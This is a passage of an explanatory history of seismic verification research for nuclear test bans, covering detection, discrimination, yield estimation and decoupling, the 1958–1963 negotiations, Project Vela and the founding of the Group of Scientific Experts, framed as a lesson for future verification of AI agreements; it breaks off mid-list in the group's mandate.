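# The Group of Scientific Experts: seismic verification research before the nuclear test-ban treaty, and its use as a model for AI

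## What a nuclear test ban asks of seismology

The Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) was a body of government-appointed seismologists that met in Geneva from 1976 to 1996. Its members designed and tested a worldwide system for detecting underground nuclear explosions. They had been working for 18 years when governments began to negotiate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, in 1994. Researchers who want agreements about artificial intelligence (AI) to be verifiable may also have to do much of their work before any negotiation starts.

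A test ban was hardest to verify underground. An explosion in the atmosphere gives off a flash that satellites can record, and it spreads radioactive debris. The United States discovered the first Soviet test, in August 1949, by routine air sampling over the Pacific. Acoustic sensors cover the oceans well because water carries sound efficiently. Rock hides the flash of an underground test and may hold in the debris, but not reliably. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), a US assessment of how well the ban could be monitored, cites Russian papers reporting that radioactivity escaped from about half the underground tests at Semipalatinsk, the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, and from all of those at Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic.

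An underground explosion always shakes the ground, but so do earthquakes. A little over 7,000 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 4, and about 60,000 reach magnitude 3. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna explain in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of the Norwegian seismological institute where all three worked, that the partial ban of 1963 left out underground tests because the science for verifying a ban on them did not yet exist.

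*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, divides the work of seismology into four tasks. A network must detect an event, locate it, identify it as an explosion and estimate its yield, which is the energy released, measured in kilotons (kt) of chemical explosive. Under a treaty that permits explosions up to some limit, whether a test was legal depends on its yield. Under a total ban any nuclear explosion is a violation, but yield still matters because governments want to know how large a test the network could miss.

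### Detecting and locating an event

An underground explosion vaporises the rock around it and sends out a shock wave that crushes the rock further off. The shock weakens as it spreads until the rock it squeezes springs back, and from there it travels on as seismic waves. Body waves pass through the Earth's interior. The first to arrive are P waves, which compress and stretch the rock along their direction of travel. S waves, which shear the rock sideways, travel at about half the speed. Surface waves are slower still and travel along the Earth's surface. The ones that matter for distant monitoring have periods of about 20 seconds.

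The waves a station records depend on its distance from the source. Distant, or teleseismic, recording uses body waves that have traveled deep into the Earth, along with surface waves. The body waves lose little strength between about 2,000 and 9,000 km, so one country can monitor another from outside its borders, as the United States mostly did until 1987. Regional recording is done closer to the source (definitions of the limit range from 1,500 to 3,000 km) and uses waves confined to the crust and uppermost mantle. Regional waves are usually stronger and richer in high frequencies, but their form depends on the local geology and they are harder to interpret.

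Regional recordings are worth the extra work for detecting small explosions. Western seismologists used teleseismic signals to document most of the 340 underground tests at Semipalatinsk when they took place. After the Soviet Union broke up, archives of regional recordings from Central Asia became available. The National Academy of Sciences reports that seismologists found another 26 nuclear explosions at the site in these archives, most of them below 1 kt.

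Noise is the main limit on detection. A good seismometer can register a movement of 0.00000001 cm, about the spacing between atoms, but wind, ocean waves and traffic move the ground all the time. Engineers can reduce the noise by choosing quiet sites and lowering the instruments into boreholes about 100 metres deep. They can also use a seismic array, which combines the records of a group of seismometers spread over an area, whereas a standard station measures motion in three directions at one point.

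A P wave from a given direction reaches each sensor in an array at a slightly different, predictable time. An analyst shifts the records in time until the signal lines up across all of them, then averages them. Averaging preserves the signal and largely cancels the noise, which differs from sensor to sensor. If the noise at 25 sensors were fully independent, averaging would cut it by a factor of five, the square root of 25, which is equivalent to 0.7 of a magnitude unit. Real noise is never fully independent, so the reduction is smaller in practice. Each set of time shifts corresponds to a direction, so the set that best aligns the signal also gives an estimate of where it came from. NORESS, an array of 25 sensors within a 3 km circle in Norway, recorded a Soviet explosion of 0.25 kt in July 1985 from 3,800 km away, with a signal about 30 times the noise.

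Arrays cost more than single stations and produce more data to transmit and store. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that single stations could match a network of arrays if there were about twice as many of them. If the number of sites was unlimited, it preferred many single stations, because local noise would then disable less of the network at a time. If a treaty capped the number of sites, it preferred arrays.

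Locating a seismic event means finding its latitude, longitude, depth and time of origin. In principle, P-wave arrival times at four stations are enough. Analysts first have to work out which signals at different stations belong to the same event, which is a serious computing problem with tens of thousands of signals a day. They then assume a source, calculate when its waves should have arrived, and adjust the source to minimise the difference from the observed times. Some error always remains because the Earth is not uniform, and seismologists express it as an ellipse that should contain the true position with a stated probability. The CTBT limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, so if the ellipse is large, inspectors might search the wrong area.

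### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that location alone could rule out a nuclear explosion for over 90% of seismic events in the Soviet Union, because they were either too deep or in too implausible a place. No nuclear test had been much deeper than 2.5 km, whereas many earthquakes start more than 10 km down. Depth estimates are uncertain, however, so in the same study the office advised treating an event as an earthquake because of its depth only if it was below 15 km with high confidence.

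For shallow events on land, seismologists distinguish explosions from earthquakes by how each generates waves. An explosion pushes outward almost equally in all directions from a small cavity, which favours P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of crust slide past each other along a fault. The sliding favours shear waves, and it also favours long wavelengths because the fault surface is much larger than an explosion's cavity. Earthquakes therefore put more of their energy into surface waves than explosions do.

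To use this difference, seismologists measure each event twice. Body-wave magnitude, mb, comes from the first few seconds of the P wave:

mb = log10(A/T) + B(d, h)

Here A is the largest vertical movement of the ground, T is the period of the wave, and B is a correction for the distance d and the depth h of the event. Surface-wave magnitude, Ms, has a similar form:

Ms = log10(A/T) + b log10(d) + C

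The constants b and C are empirical. Both scales are logarithmic, so an increase of one unit means ten times the amplitude. According to the National Academy of Sciences, the surface waves of a shallow earthquake are typically 6 to 8 times as large as those of an explosion with body waves of the same size. That is a difference of 0.8 to 0.9 on the Ms scale, and earthquakes and explosions fall into separate groups on a plot of Ms against mb.

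The test rests more on observation than on theory. Early theory implied that explosions would generate almost none of the surface waves that shake the ground from side to side. In the early 1960s seismologists found that some explosions generated strong ones, and after that they gave little weight to a predicted difference until it had passed tests on real events. They are still studying the details. Howe, Ekström and Richards (2020), in *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses*, reported that the depth of burial significantly affects the surface waves an explosion produces, which directly affects the comparison.

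A more serious weakness is that the test usually fails for events well below magnitude 4, because distant stations can no longer pick out their surface waves. There are also many more earthquakes to identify at these sizes, about eight times as many for each unit down the magnitude scale. As a rough rule, an event recorded at distant stations must be half a magnitude unit larger to be identified than to be detected.

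For smaller events, analysts compare the frequency content of different regional waves. By 2002 they had shown that this method could distinguish earthquakes from explosions down to magnitude 3 in many regions. However, the best pair of waves to compare varies from place to place, and analysts need records of earlier events in the same area. They needed several months to identify an event of about magnitude 2.5 near the Novaya Zemlya test site on 31 December 1992 as an earthquake.

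Mining also complicates verification, because a chemical explosion fired as a single deep charge is seismically the same as a small nuclear one. Most mine blasts consist of many small charges with short delays between them, and high-frequency recordings can reveal this pattern. The absence of the pattern doesn't prove that an explosion was nuclear, since some mine blasts are single charges.

### From magnitude to yield

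Seismologists obtained the relation between magnitude and yield by comparing signals with explosions of known or independently estimated size. For hard rock in a geologically stable region the usual form is

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log10(Y)

where Y is the yield in kilotons. The National Academy of Sciences gives these constants for Semipalatinsk, on the basis of a 1992 study of which Ringdal was the lead author. The relation holds for a tamped explosion, one with little or no space between the device and the rock. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so 1 kt gives a magnitude of 4.45. Ten kilotons give 5.20. Run backwards, the formula shows how sensitive yield estimates are: an error of 0.3 in magnitude changes the yield by a factor of about 2.5.

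The slope is 0.75, lower than it would be at constant depth, because testers usually bury larger devices deeper, where less of the energy turns into seismic waves. For small explosions at a fixed depth, the Academy's alternative is mb = 4.4 + log10(Y). The two formulas agree closely at 1 kt but differ more at lower yields. A magnitude of 3.5 corresponds to 55 tons by the first formula and 125 tons by the second.

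Geology can matter more than the choice of formula. Old, stable crust transmits seismic waves well, while young, active crust absorbs them. The constant is 4.45 for Semipalatinsk but about 4.25 for the northern Novaya Zemlya site. The material around the device has a larger effect. To match the magnitude of a shot in hard rock, a shot in clay or water can need only a tenth of the yield or less, while one in soft rock may need ten times the yield or more. For hard rock in general, the Office of Technology Assessment equated 1 kt with a magnitude of about 4.0, almost half a unit below the Semipalatinsk value.

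Seismologists are still revising the constants that relate magnitude to yield. Howe and colleagues derived a new relation for Semipalatinsk, which their abstract gives as mb = 4.55 + log10(Y). As printed, this would give a 150 kt explosion a magnitude of 6.7, compared with 6.1 from the older formula. The gap is so wide that the printed formula may be missing a coefficient on the log term. In *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, Peacock (2026) is fitting a relation to the Soviet programme of non-military explosions in various types of competent rock. The figure of roughly magnitude 4.5 for 1 kt has held up well in stable hard rock but is a poor guide elsewhere.

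### Decoupling

All of this assumes that the tester does not try to hide the explosion. The most serious way to hide one is decoupling, which means firing the device in a large underground cavity so that the signal is much weaker. A tamped explosion melts and cracks the surrounding rock and produces strong waves. In a big enough cavity, most of the energy instead raises the pressure of the gas inside. If the pressure on the walls stays below the elastic limit of the rock, the walls spring back undamaged, and seismologists call the explosion fully decoupled.

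The cavity has to be very large. In salt at a depth of about 1 km, a 1 kt explosion needs a spherical cavity with a radius of about 25 metres. At a given depth the volume must grow in proportion to the yield, so 10 kt would need a radius of about 54 metres. The United States fired 0.38 kt in a salt cavity in 1966 and found the signal reduced by a factor of about 70. In 1976 the Soviet Union fired 8 to 10 kt in a salt cavity big enough to decouple about 3 kt fully. This reduced the signal by a factor of only about 15, and stations as far away as Canada recorded it. As of 2002 nobody had experience of a nuclear explosion in a hard-rock cavity, though hard rock is far more common than suitable salt. The reduction also depends on frequency. At high frequencies it is probably only a factor of 7 to 10, which is another reason to use regional stations.

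The estimated magnitude of a decoupled 1 kt explosion depends on whether one divides the yield or the signal's amplitude by 70. Dividing the yield gives 1/70 kt, or about 14 tons, which corresponds to a magnitude of about 3.1 under the Semipalatinsk formula. Dividing the amplitude lowers the magnitude by log10(70), or 1.85, to 2.6.

| Explosion | mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log10(Y) | mb = 4.4 + log10(Y) |
|---|---|---|
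| 10 kt, tamped | 5.20 | (for small explosions only) |
| 1 kt, tamped | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| 1 kt, decoupled, yield divided by 70 | 3.07 | 2.55 |
| 1 kt, decoupled, signal divided by 70 | 2.60 | 2.55 |

The lower figure is probably nearer the truth. The factor of 70 is a ratio of signals, and the slope of 0.75 comes from burying larger devices deeper, which has nothing to do with cavities. With the fixed-depth formula, the discrepancy nearly disappears. The Office of Technology Assessment's example, a drop from 4.0 to about 2.0, is lower still. A difference of half a magnitude unit means a signal about three times weaker and between two and three times as many earthquakes to sort through. From 1959 onwards, the argument over whether any government could build such a cavity in secret was as much political as technical.

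### What a detection threshold means

Seismologists summarise a network's performance as a detection threshold, the magnitude at which the network detects a stated share of events, usually 90%. To count an event as detected, the Office of Technology Assessment required a signal at at least four stations and the National Academy of Sciences required one at three or more, so their thresholds are not directly comparable.

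The threshold is defined by a probability because the conditions for detection change. Noise at a station varies, and seismic waves from explosions of equal size lose different amounts of energy on their way to it. An explosion at the 90% threshold has a one in ten chance of going undetected. A somewhat smaller one is more likely to be missed, but the network may still detect it.

A government planning a secret test would care how often the network detects explosions below its published threshold. Suppose it needed five tests to develop a weapon, each of a size that the network detects only 30% of the time. If the detections were independent, the chance of all five escaping would be 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. The Office of Technology Assessment added that a single station will often record an event very clearly even when the others do not, and that one clear record would lead analysts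 to search for signals at the other stations. An evader would therefore want to stay well below the threshold. The threshold also doesn't guarantee that monitors can identify a test, because detecting an event doesn't establish what it was.

For years, American estimates of detection thresholds were too high. Analysts calculated an event's magnitude by averaging the readings of several stations. When an event was small, the stations with the weakest signals recorded only noise and were left out of the average, so the event looked larger than it was. When seismologists recognised the bias in the late 1970s, they found that the small events they had been detecting in the Soviet Union were 0.2 to 0.4 magnitude units smaller than they had thought. The networks could detect explosions down to half the yield that seismologists had claimed.

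### From the 1958 conference to the treaty

Experts from eight countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss how to verify a test ban. Those three governments agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kt. According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), the Reagan administration rejected the treaty over verification and negotiated new verification protocols from 1987. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990.

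The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (CCD), the standing forum for arms-control negotiations in Geneva, set up the GSE in 1976. The Committee on Disarmament replaced the CCD in 1979 and became the Conference on Disarmament (CD) in 1984. Later accounts, including that of Ringdal and colleagues, often credit the CD with founding the group, although the forum did not yet have that name.

Negotiations on a comprehensive ban opened in the Conference on Disarmament (CD) in 1994. President Clinton first considered a treaty of limited duration that allowed very small explosions, but in 1995 he chose a permanent ban on nuclear explosions of any yield. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. It is still not in force because some of the 44 named countries that must ratify it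 first have not done so.

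## Expert judgement and national research, 1957 to 1973

When governments first asked scientists how to verify a ban on underground tests, the scientists had data from only one contained nuclear explosion. This was Rainier, a 1.7 kt test that the United States fired in Nevada on 19 September 1957. Weapons laboratories had begun to move tests underground because of fallout. In 1956 they had waited as long as three weeks for winds that would keep local fallout acceptable.

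The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American testing, first announced that seismographs had detected Rainier's signal no more than 400 km away. After protests from scientists who knew this was wrong, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 km, citing a recording from Alaska. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, a history of the early negotiations, doubt the second figure too. The Alaskan record contains many signals of similar size in the same 24 hours, and about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as Rainier's. An analyst who did not already know the time of the explosion would have struggled to pick out its signal.

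### The working group of March 1958

Early in 1958 James Killian, President Eisenhower's science adviser, appointed a group under the physicist Hans Bethe to study whether the United States could monitor a test ban. At the time, according to the *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, the American detection system could pick up underground explosions of 10 kt or more with 90 to 100% certainty but could not identify them as nuclear.

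The President's Science Advisory Committee (1958) forwarded the group's report on 28 March. Bethe and his colleagues wanted about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, immediate access for mobile inspection teams to suspicious sites, and the right to fly over parts of both countries on certain occasions. They expected the network to take about two years to become fully operational. Richards and Zavales put the number of stations in the Soviet Union at 24, but the declassified text supports the larger figure. Even if the group had spaced its stations evenly over the two countries, about 50 would have been in the Soviet Union.

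Edward Teller, a leading opponent of a test ban, overstated his case when he complained that the group had ignored deliberate evasion. The report has an appendix by Bethe and Harold Brown, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, on concealing underground tests. A better criticism is that the group had no diplomats or political scientists but still offered opinions on how much detection was enough. Killian's covering letter excludes the question of whether tests should stop, but the group suggested that a ban might not need a high probability of detection if the Soviet Union could not risk being caught. The Rainier data had no bearing on this judgement about how a government would behave.

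### The Geneva Conference of Experts

Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts in April 1958. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at first objected that ending tests was a political matter, then agreed in May. Soviet officials regarded the meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, but the State Department sent three fairly junior observers.

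The experts met from 1 July to 21 August. Herbert Scoville, a Central Intelligence Agency official who had served on Bethe's group, described the talks in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article for the agency's readers. He wrote that Soviet scientists tended to argue from simplified theory and to make detection look easy, whereas the Americans relied on statistics from past tests. The difference mattered less for explosions in the atmosphere, where the Americans could produce more than 200 observations overnight to correct a Soviet estimate. For underground explosions, both sides extrapolated from Rainier, earthquakes and chemical explosions.

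The experts had one accepted way to tell an earthquake from an explosion, which was to check whether the ground first moved up or down. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the first P wave should lift the ground at every distant station. An earthquake also pulls in some directions, so the ground should first drop at some stations. A clear downward first movement at any station therefore rules out an explosion. Upward readings alone cannot confirm one, because the event might be an earthquake whose downward signals were too weak to read. Western delegates wanted strong signals at five or more stations for this reason.

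The five-station rule largely determined the size of the network. Brown and Richard Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to 1 kt or more would take about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet delegation had proposed 100 to 110 stations, spaced to suit acoustic detection of atmospheric tests and supplemented by existing seismic stations. The British and Americans objected that a government running its own stations could make an upward movement look like a downward one by swapping a few wires.

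William Penney, who headed the British delegation, found a compromise by raising the target from 1 kt to 5 kt. The network then needed 160 to 170 posts on land by Western criteria, or 130 by Soviet criteria. The Soviet delegation accepted the Western number shortly before the conference ended, even though it meant 15 to 20 posts in the Soviet Union with at least 30 people at each.

Later accounts put the total at 160 to 180 posts, depending on whether they count ships. The N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*, a newspaper summary of the conference report from the time of its publication, lists 160 to 170 ground stations and about 10 ships, or 170 to 180 posts. It also divides 170 land posts by region: 37 in Asia, 24 in North America, 16 each in South America and Africa, 7 in Australia, 6 in Europe, 4 in Antarctica and 60 on islands.

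The experts agreed that this network would identify at least 90% of seismic events equivalent to 5 kt or more, but only a small percentage of those equivalent to 1 kt. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest. The Soviets estimated that 20 events a year above 5 kt would go unidentified, and the Americans estimated 100. If these were a tenth of the total, the two sides differed fivefold on how many earthquakes of that size there were, a question better records could have settled.

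The delegates did not settle what should trigger an inspection. Western delegates wanted one for every suspicious event that the network failed to identify. The Soviet delegates wanted the control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. Inspections would have been difficult under either rule. Scoville expected a team to search for recent mine workings and signs of supply traffic, and perhaps to drill many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample.

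Scoville also used the talks to judge Soviet intentions. The Soviet delegates had pressed for a sensitive network and made concessions on inspection, foreign observers and sampling flights, so he concluded that Moscow was not planning secret tests and would sooner abandon a moratorium openly than be caught cheating. The Soviet Union did resume testing openly in 1961. His forecast was good, but he based it on Soviet bargaining behaviour rather than seismology.

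### New data and the decoupling theory

The consensus lasted about four months. Diplomatic negotiations opened on 31 October 1958, just after Hardtack II, an American test series in Nevada that included eight underground explosions. Only two of them, Logan at 5 kt and Blanca at 19 kt, gave seismic data good enough to assess the Geneva network. On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told Tsarapkin that the network would identify 90% of events only if they were larger than about 20 kt.

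The revision had two main causes. American seismologists decided that they had overestimated Rainier's magnitude because the seven best stations near the explosion had recorded unusually strong signals. They lowered it from 4.25 to 4.06, which meant that more earthquakes were as large as a given explosion. They also found that first motion was harder to read than they had assumed, because the signal had to be three times as large as the noise rather than twice as large.

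According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led the American delegation in 1958, defended the new results to officials as considerably more reliable than the Rainier data. The three new explosions were better evidence than Rainier alone, but all three were in Nevada, and American seismologists used them to predict how explosions would look in the Soviet Union.

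Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, gave Congress the most influential version of these predictions in 1959. He testified that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a 5 kt explosion, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. Richards and Zavales compare his figures with later ones.

| Quantity | Romney, 1959 | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more, per year | about 20,000 | about 7,500 |
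| Magnitude that a dense global network reliably detects | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
| Yield at magnitude 4.75 | about 19 kt | about 10 kt in Nevada, 2.5 kt at Semipalatinsk |
| Soviet and Chinese earthquakes indistinguishable from 5 kt, per year | 100 to 500 | about zero |

Romney apparently used the relation m = 3.9 + (2/3) log10(Y), which gives a 5 kt explosion a magnitude of about 4.4. The formula that seismologists later derived for Semipalatinsk gives about 5.0. Because smaller earthquakes are more common, this difference of 0.6 makes the number of comparable earthquakes about 3.5 times too high. Romney's overall earthquake count was also 2.7 times too high. Together, the two errors make his estimate of comparable earthquakes more than nine times too high, before any allowance for better identification methods.

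The 1958 experts came closer to the truth than the seismologists who corrected them in 1959, even though they had less data. Richards and Zavales argue that the Geneva network would have far exceeded the capability its designers claimed. The experts were partly lucky, because they had relied on first motion, and identification later came to depend much more on surface waves. The 1959 correction was wrong mainly because the seismologists treated Nevada as typical.

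Soviet scientists had some evidence that an underground explosion could give a much stronger seismic signal than one of the same size under Rainier conditions. On 3 March 1960 they fired 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan, and reported a signal as strong as a 5 kt explosion would give under Rainier conditions. Albert Latter of RAND, Richard's brother, said he did not accept the claim because the Russians had given no confirming details. The Americans could not check it because there was no agreed way to exchange the recordings. Modern estimates give a magnitude of about 4.5 in both cases, so the Soviet report was correct.

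The Soviet delegates at first refused to discuss the Hardtack data for a weaker reason, that the seismometers were not the model the conference had specified. When a technical working group took up the data late in 1959, the delegates raised stronger objections. Fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded Logan and Blanca had been calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. Some of those were 1,000 to 2,000 km from the explosions, in a shadow zone where the structure of the upper mantle weakens the waves. The Americans included these stations in their averages, which lowered the magnitudes and so raised the number of earthquakes that looked like explosions. The group could not agree on a joint statement, and the three delegations attached separate conclusions to its report.

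In early 1959 Albert Latter had also put forward the theory of decoupling, calculating that exploding a bomb in a big enough cavity could reduce its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Bethe later recalled that when he and Latter presented the theory to the working group, the Russians seemed stunned that anyone thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. They eventually accepted the physics but denied that decoupling would work in practice. The British reported small TNT experiments that seemed to support Latter. In March 1960 the United States fired larger chemical charges in cavities under Project Cowboy. These tests confirmed the effect, but the reduction was less than a factor of 300, as it was in the nuclear shot of 1966.

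### How governments used the uncertainty

Neither government waited for better measurements before taking a position. On 13 April 1959 Eisenhower proposed a ban limited to the tests he considered policeable, those in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 km. Khrushchev rejected it and replied that all tests were policeable. American officials wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections automatically, so every upward revision in the number of unidentified earthquakes would mean more inspections on Soviet territory. Soviet officials insisted that the number of inspections was a political choice, which let them limit foreign inspections even if the earthquake estimates rose.

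Domestic opponents of a test ban also used the uncertainty. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on lessons from arms control, describes the argument over decoupling, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Opponents assumed the most favourable conditions for an evader and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying. Supporters emphasised how hard the cavity would be to build and what would happen to a government caught using one. Both sides could cite real physics, but deciding how much risk to accept was not a matter of physics.

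In February 1960 the United States proposed a partial solution. The treaty would ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, and inspectors would visit about 30% of unidentified events. The Americans expected this to mean 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, which implies about 67 unidentified events there. In March the Soviet government accepted the threshold and a joint research programme. It also asked for a moratorium on smaller tests and offered no inspection quota.

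The United States had proposed a threshold of magnitude 4.75 and the Soviet government had agreed to it, but neither side realised how unequal it would be. American experts thought that magnitude 4.75 corresponded to about 20 kt. It turned out to correspond to about 10 kt in Nevada and only about 2.5 kt at Semipalatinsk, where the Soviet Union had not yet tested underground. The limit would therefore have held Soviet tests to a quarter of the yield allowed to American ones.

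The negotiators also disagreed about the network. In May 1960 the United States proposed a first phase of 47 posts, 21 of them in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union proposed 68, with 15 on its own territory. Two days before the American offer, Secretary of State Christian Herter learned of a Defense Department study that put the cost of the 21 Soviet posts at $1 billion to $5 billion. The estimate included large airfields and hired icebreakers, and officials discarded it a few weeks later.

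The *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* of March 1962 contains agreed conclusions that a treaty relying on national detection systems would need objective criteria for triggering inspections and a procedure for certifying that an event met them, but nobody had yet made a specific proposal.

By early 1963 the dispute was mainly over the number of on-site inspections, although the two sides still differed over treaty language and how inspections would be conducted. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist, and the history of the American position supports him, since Washington had wanted 20 in 1960. An estimate of unidentified earthquakes might justify a quota of 20 or 7, but how many to visit depends on how much a government fears being deceived and how much it fears spies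 among the inspectors.

The talks failed, and the three governments settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty that summer. Richards and Zavales think the belief that seismology was inadequate did much to prevent a comprehensive ban, although the leaders of all three governments apparently favoured one. They also calculate that seismologists reached the capability the United States had wanted in 1963 by the late 1960s, without the Geneva network. They estimate that the network would have made monitoring about ten times better than that. Better seismology still might not have produced a treaty in 1963, because the gap between three and seven inspections a year was small compared with the technical uncertainty on either side, and governments that wanted an agreement badly enough could have agreed on a number in between.

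### The Berkner panel and Vela

The argument led to a great deal of research funding. When the Hardtack data came in, Killian appointed a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to find ways of improving the Geneva network without adding manned posts. It met on 6 and 7 January 1959. Its members included Romney, Bethe and leading academic seismologists such as Frank Press and Jack Oliver. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* contains the panel's first conclusions.

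The panel considered 13 techniques and found four promising:

- Analysts could compare surface waves, which the members conservatively estimated would identify 25% of events equivalent to 5 kt or more as earthquakes.
- Engineers could fill the gaps between manned posts with unmanned stations 170 km apart.
- Each post could have 100 seismometers in place of 10. If noise at the instruments were independent, this would improve the ratio of signal to noise by a factor of 3.2, but the panel expected only 1.5 to 2.5.
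- Seismometers in holes several thousand feet deep might improve the detection of small signals about tenfold, though the results were incomplete.

The unmanned stations show how far a technical solution could be from a politically acceptable one. The panel suggested limiting them to earthquake regions, perhaps a fifth of the world's land, but at a spacing of 170 km that would still require about 1,200 stations. The equipment for each would cost $10,000 to $30,000, not including access roads or helicopter pads, and each would need a visit every month or two. In the same period, the Soviet Union was negotiating over whether to accept 15 manned posts or 21.

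The January report did not cover decoupling. Richards and Zavales cite a report of 16 March in which the panel estimated that setting off an explosion in a cavity could probably make it look ten times smaller. The panel also wanted sample detection networks set up at once, to expose design problems and to put estimates of capability on a firmer basis, using experiment instead of calculation. The United States began to act on this alone. The State Department's *Talking Paper* describes plans for five more stations of the Geneva type, 10 to 15 simpler ones, and a trial grid of 15 unmanned stations in an earthquake region.

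Only a few dozen institutions practised seismology at the time. Most stations recorded on paper that outsiders rarely saw, and a single instrument could not record both strong and weak signals. Pure seismology in the United States had received about $0.7 million a year in national support. The Berkner panel proposed about 25 times as much, roughly $18 million a year, for new instruments and research, plus $12 million in each of two years for explosions. The government funded seismology at the recommended level.

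Most of it came through Project Vela, whose seismic part was called Vela Uniform. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the research arm of the Defense Department, started the programme in 1959. It wanted better ways to verify a treaty, but the United States also needed to know what the Soviet Union was testing, and the same instruments served both purposes. The overlap caused trouble in Geneva. Vela's planners wanted to set off small nuclear explosions for seismic research, and the Soviet government feared that the Americans would use them to develop weapons. The fear had some basis, because the Defense Department planned to attach weapons-effects experiments to the explosions. The two sides could not agree on safeguards, so the United States postponed the nuclear explosions indefinitely but went ahead with the chemical ones.

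Vela's most widely used product was the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey set up about 125 stations, most of them abroad, which recorded continuously in one format on photographic paper. Researchers could then compare earthquakes and explosions recorded in many countries without first working out how each instrument behaved. The records also helped geologists develop the theory of plate tectonics in the 1960s. Although the network was built with military funding, its data were openly available, so academic seismologists could check official claims about detection in a way that had been impossible in 1959.

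ARPA also paid for seismic arrays. The United States decided to build seven small ones, based on the Geneva design, to detect Soviet tests. The first, at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, appeared able to detect events of magnitude 4 from more than 3,000 km away, although an event had to be equivalent to about 5 kt to be identified reliably. Later in the 1960s ARPA built a much larger array in Montana and then looked for a site closer to the Soviet Union.

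It chose southeastern Norway, where the geology was good for recording Soviet explosions. As Ringdal and colleagues recount, the two governments signed an agreement in 1968, and Norwegian defence researchers finished the array in 1970. It had 22 groups of instruments spread over an area 110 km across. Each group contained six short-period seismometers for body waves and one long-period instrument for surface waves. The United States paid for construction and operation. A small Norwegian staff and invited specialists worked on the data and held workshops for experts from many countries, so an array built to meet a national intelligence need became a centre for international research. The centre depended on one foreign agency, ARPA, which changed its priorities in 1976 and cut the size of the array.

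### The SIPRI study and the meeting of July 1973

By the late 1960s seismologists had explosion data that the Geneva experts of 1958 had lacked. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) brought together specialists from ten countries, including four nuclear powers, to assess it. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a lecture by an Italian seismologist who took part in the GSE meetings in Geneva, dates their study to 1969 and summarises its findings. The specialists judged that explosions of 10 kt or more were easy to detect anywhere, and that those of 1 to 10 kt were detectable in most regions. Explosions below 1 kt were difficult to detect, especially if the tester used decoupling. The specialists thought that 50 to 100 high-quality stations could monitor the world effectively, whereas the 1958 experts had wanted 160 to 170 posts on land for a threshold of 5 kt.

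The SIPRI group had far better evidence than the 1958 conference, and its members did not have to defend a negotiating position. But its network was still hypothetical. Nobody had shown that stations in different countries could send their readings to a common centre in time, or that the operators would measure signals the same way.

In December 1969 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution inviting governments to list the seismic stations whose records they would guarantee to supply. Canadian seismologists then assessed how well those stations together could detect and identify underground explosions. Assessing existing instruments was a more modest task than designing an ideal network.

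Experts continued to meet occasionally at the CCD, the disarmament forum in Geneva. The meeting on 10 July 1973 included delegates from Sweden, the United States, Canada, Japan, Italy and Britain. Console lists seven papers. The Americans submitted a research programme and comments on a Japanese paper about measuring magnitudes. Sweden reviewed its recent research, Japan compared earthquakes and explosions recorded at its Matsushiro observatory, and Italy discussed the prospects for international cooperation. The delegates were reporting national work, and the meeting left them with no joint task.

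Two of the Swedish participants, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson of the Swedish Defence Research Establishment, concluded that occasional meetings of this kind would not produce concrete results. They wanted a standing group of experts under the CCD, with a clear mandate from governments and a consistent agenda. The CCD set one up three years later.

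## The Group of Scientific Experts and its design for a global network

Sweden won agreement for a standing group in less than four months. On 26 March 1976 its delegation gave the CCD a paper on the test-ban issue and another on international measures to monitor a ban, which included a map of an example network. Console lists nine more papers from April, submitted by Norway, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and the United States. Sweden formally proposed the group on 22 April, and the CCD agreed to it on 22 July.

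### The mandate

The full text of the decision is in the annual report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1976). Governments asked the experts to specify an international monitoring system under five headings:

- a global network of seismological stations, selected from existing and planned ones
- the data that each station would have to supply for detecting, locating and identifying events
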